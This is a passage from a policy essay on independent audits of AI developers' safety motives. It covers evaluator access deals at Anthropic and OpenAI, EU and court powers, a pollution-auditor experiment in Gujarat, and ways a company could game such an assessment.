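In January 2026, the proposal described the first level as the best of current practice and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It projected that the second level would become practical by the middle of the year, but said the top two weren't yet feasible. It warned that auditors at the first two levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. So an assessor could attempt the seven steps at the second level, but should say clearly that the test might miss deliberate deception.

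Access has improved since then, mostly because developers made promises after the summer's incidents. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that this work has no uniform rules, which leaves evaluators with less power than the companies they assess.

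Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, says that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para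 auditar sus propios* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks.

This may be enough to attempt most of the seven steps at Anthropic, but customer data, model architecture and legally privileged documents remain off limits. An assessor of motives can do without the first two, but the lack of privileged documents could be a problem. If a company's lawyers estimate the likely fine, that estimate is probably privileged, so the assessor would not see one of the most important records of the company's incentives. Courts often deal with this by requiring a list of withheld documents with their dates, authors and general subjects. At Linden, such a list would have shown that the lawyers wrote their memo five days after the decision, even if no outsider could read the memo itself.

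Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has Anthropic's lowest tier of access, so it investigates narrow questions and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can use some of the internal resources available to OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and discussions with staff. They will examine how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards and tests work. METR, for example, will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.

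These questions are valuable, but they aren't about the company's motives. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz complains that none of the assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and that the evaluators have much less access than employees. The evaluator Transluce may come closest in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to conduct a second assessment that would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

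OpenAI's rules on publication would also make interviews harder to use. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. If a tester says that a director refused a delay in a private conversation, and there is no written record, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

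Staff also have to feel safe talking to an assessor. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help if managers couldn't find out who had said what.

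### What can the law add?

Developers granted all this access voluntarily and could withdraw it. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

The European Commission's powers are closer to those of a bank regulator. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has these powers to check compliance and investigate serious risks, and a developer could argue that minutes about the cost of a delay are relevant to neither.

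Illinois will also require audits by law from 2028, so a developer can't refuse one. The result will still depend on how much the auditor is allowed to see and who chooses the auditor.

Lawsuits are another way to obtain internal records. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its "internal culture" puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over emails and minutes that no voluntary evaluator has seen. These might be excellent evidence, but each side's lawyers will publicise only the parts that help their case. An assessor would want the complete set, including the decisions that neither side mentioned.

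### Who should choose and pay the assessor?

Companies usually hire their own auditors, so an auditor who writes a harsh report could lose the next contract. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

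The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other people to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory complied. The factories then polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

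Some auditing firms worked under both systems, and they also reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system's problem was mainly its incentives rather than which auditors it used. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't fully separate the effect of random assignment from those of the central fund and the repeated measurements.

An AI developer's motives are harder to check than its pollution because no instrument can measure them, so an assessor has more room to be generous without anyone noticing. A lenient assessor of Linden could assume that few customers bought the model later and that a fine was unlikely, and report a *g* of $150 million when a strict one would report $30 million. The Gujarat reforms could still work with small changes. A public body could assign assessors from an approved list and pay them from a fee charged to every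 large developer. It could also give a random sample of case files to a second team and publish any large differences between the two teams' estimates.

AI developers currently choose their own evaluators. How these evaluators are paid varies, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture could lose more than the evaluation fee if it angered Anthropic, so it would be a poor choice to judge Anthropic's motives.

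Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR, a nonprofit, announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That makes it less dependent on any developer's fees, but it still needs a developer's permission to keep its desks and computers.

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic so far. METR (2025) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found the company's redactions justified on balance. But METR (2026) concluded in May that a later report, on the risks of automating AI research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected, for example, that a staff survey was too small to reveal much about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR far more access. A company that wanted only praise would probably have picked another assessor, although rejecting a well-known critic during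 a scandal would have looked terrible.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that there be a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor. It proposes standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to audit the auditors. These rules would address the problem seen in Gujarat, but they would work best if the developer also lost its power to choose the auditor.

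### Could a developer game the test?

A published test gives companies a reason to do well on it. Suppose hospitals will give Linden an extra $60 million of business if the assessor's next report is favourable. A delay that would have had a *g* of $90 million now has a *g* of $30 million, so it is weaker evidence of concern for safety. The assessor can correct for this by counting the value of a good report as an incentive to wait. Decisions made before anyone knew about the test need no correction, so the first assessment may be the most revealing. Regulators can keep the incentive small by not rewarding good results with lighter rules.

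Linden might also fake a sacrifice by announcing a March launch, knowing that the model won't be ready until May, and then describing the two-month gap as a safety delay. The assessor could probably detect this from engineering schedules and chip orders. Linden could also keep requests out of the log by telling testers to raise concerns only in conversation. If testers logged four requests per model before the test existed and one afterwards, the assessor should ask them why. Interviews would also turn up some of the missing cases.

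Directors who expect an assessor to read the minutes can fill them with sincere-sounding remarks about hospitals. The best safeguard is to give more weight to records that people need for their ordinary work, such as chat messages, budgets, drafts and pay decisions. Faking all of these consistently would take a lot of effort, and many people would have to know about it. Linden could also deposit a copy of its log with an outside body each month, so that nobody could rewrite a case after it became embarrassing. A few directors could still discuss the real reason in person without leaving a record. An assessor should be suspicious if the minutes are complete and polished but there are almost no messages about a $90 million decision.

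The small number of conflict cases is harder to fix. A company that agrees to only half of all costly requests still has a one in eight chance of agreeing to three in a row. Lowering the threshold from $5 million to $1 million would produce more cases, but a company that gives up $1 million may not give up $100 million. Combining cases from several years of assessments would help more, as long as the cases had similar dangers and costs. Until then, the assessor should report a wide range, or report that *V* is unknown if the log contains no conflict cases.

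Leaders also change, and a new board could have a completely different *V*. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every audit finding list its assumptions and expire automatically when they stop being true. The report on Linden could therefore expire if the company replaced its chief executive or most of its directors, or went public. A new assessment could start with the new leaders' first few decisions. If they treated costly requests much as the old leaders had, the assessor would have better evidence that the company's concern for safety did not depend on the people who had left.
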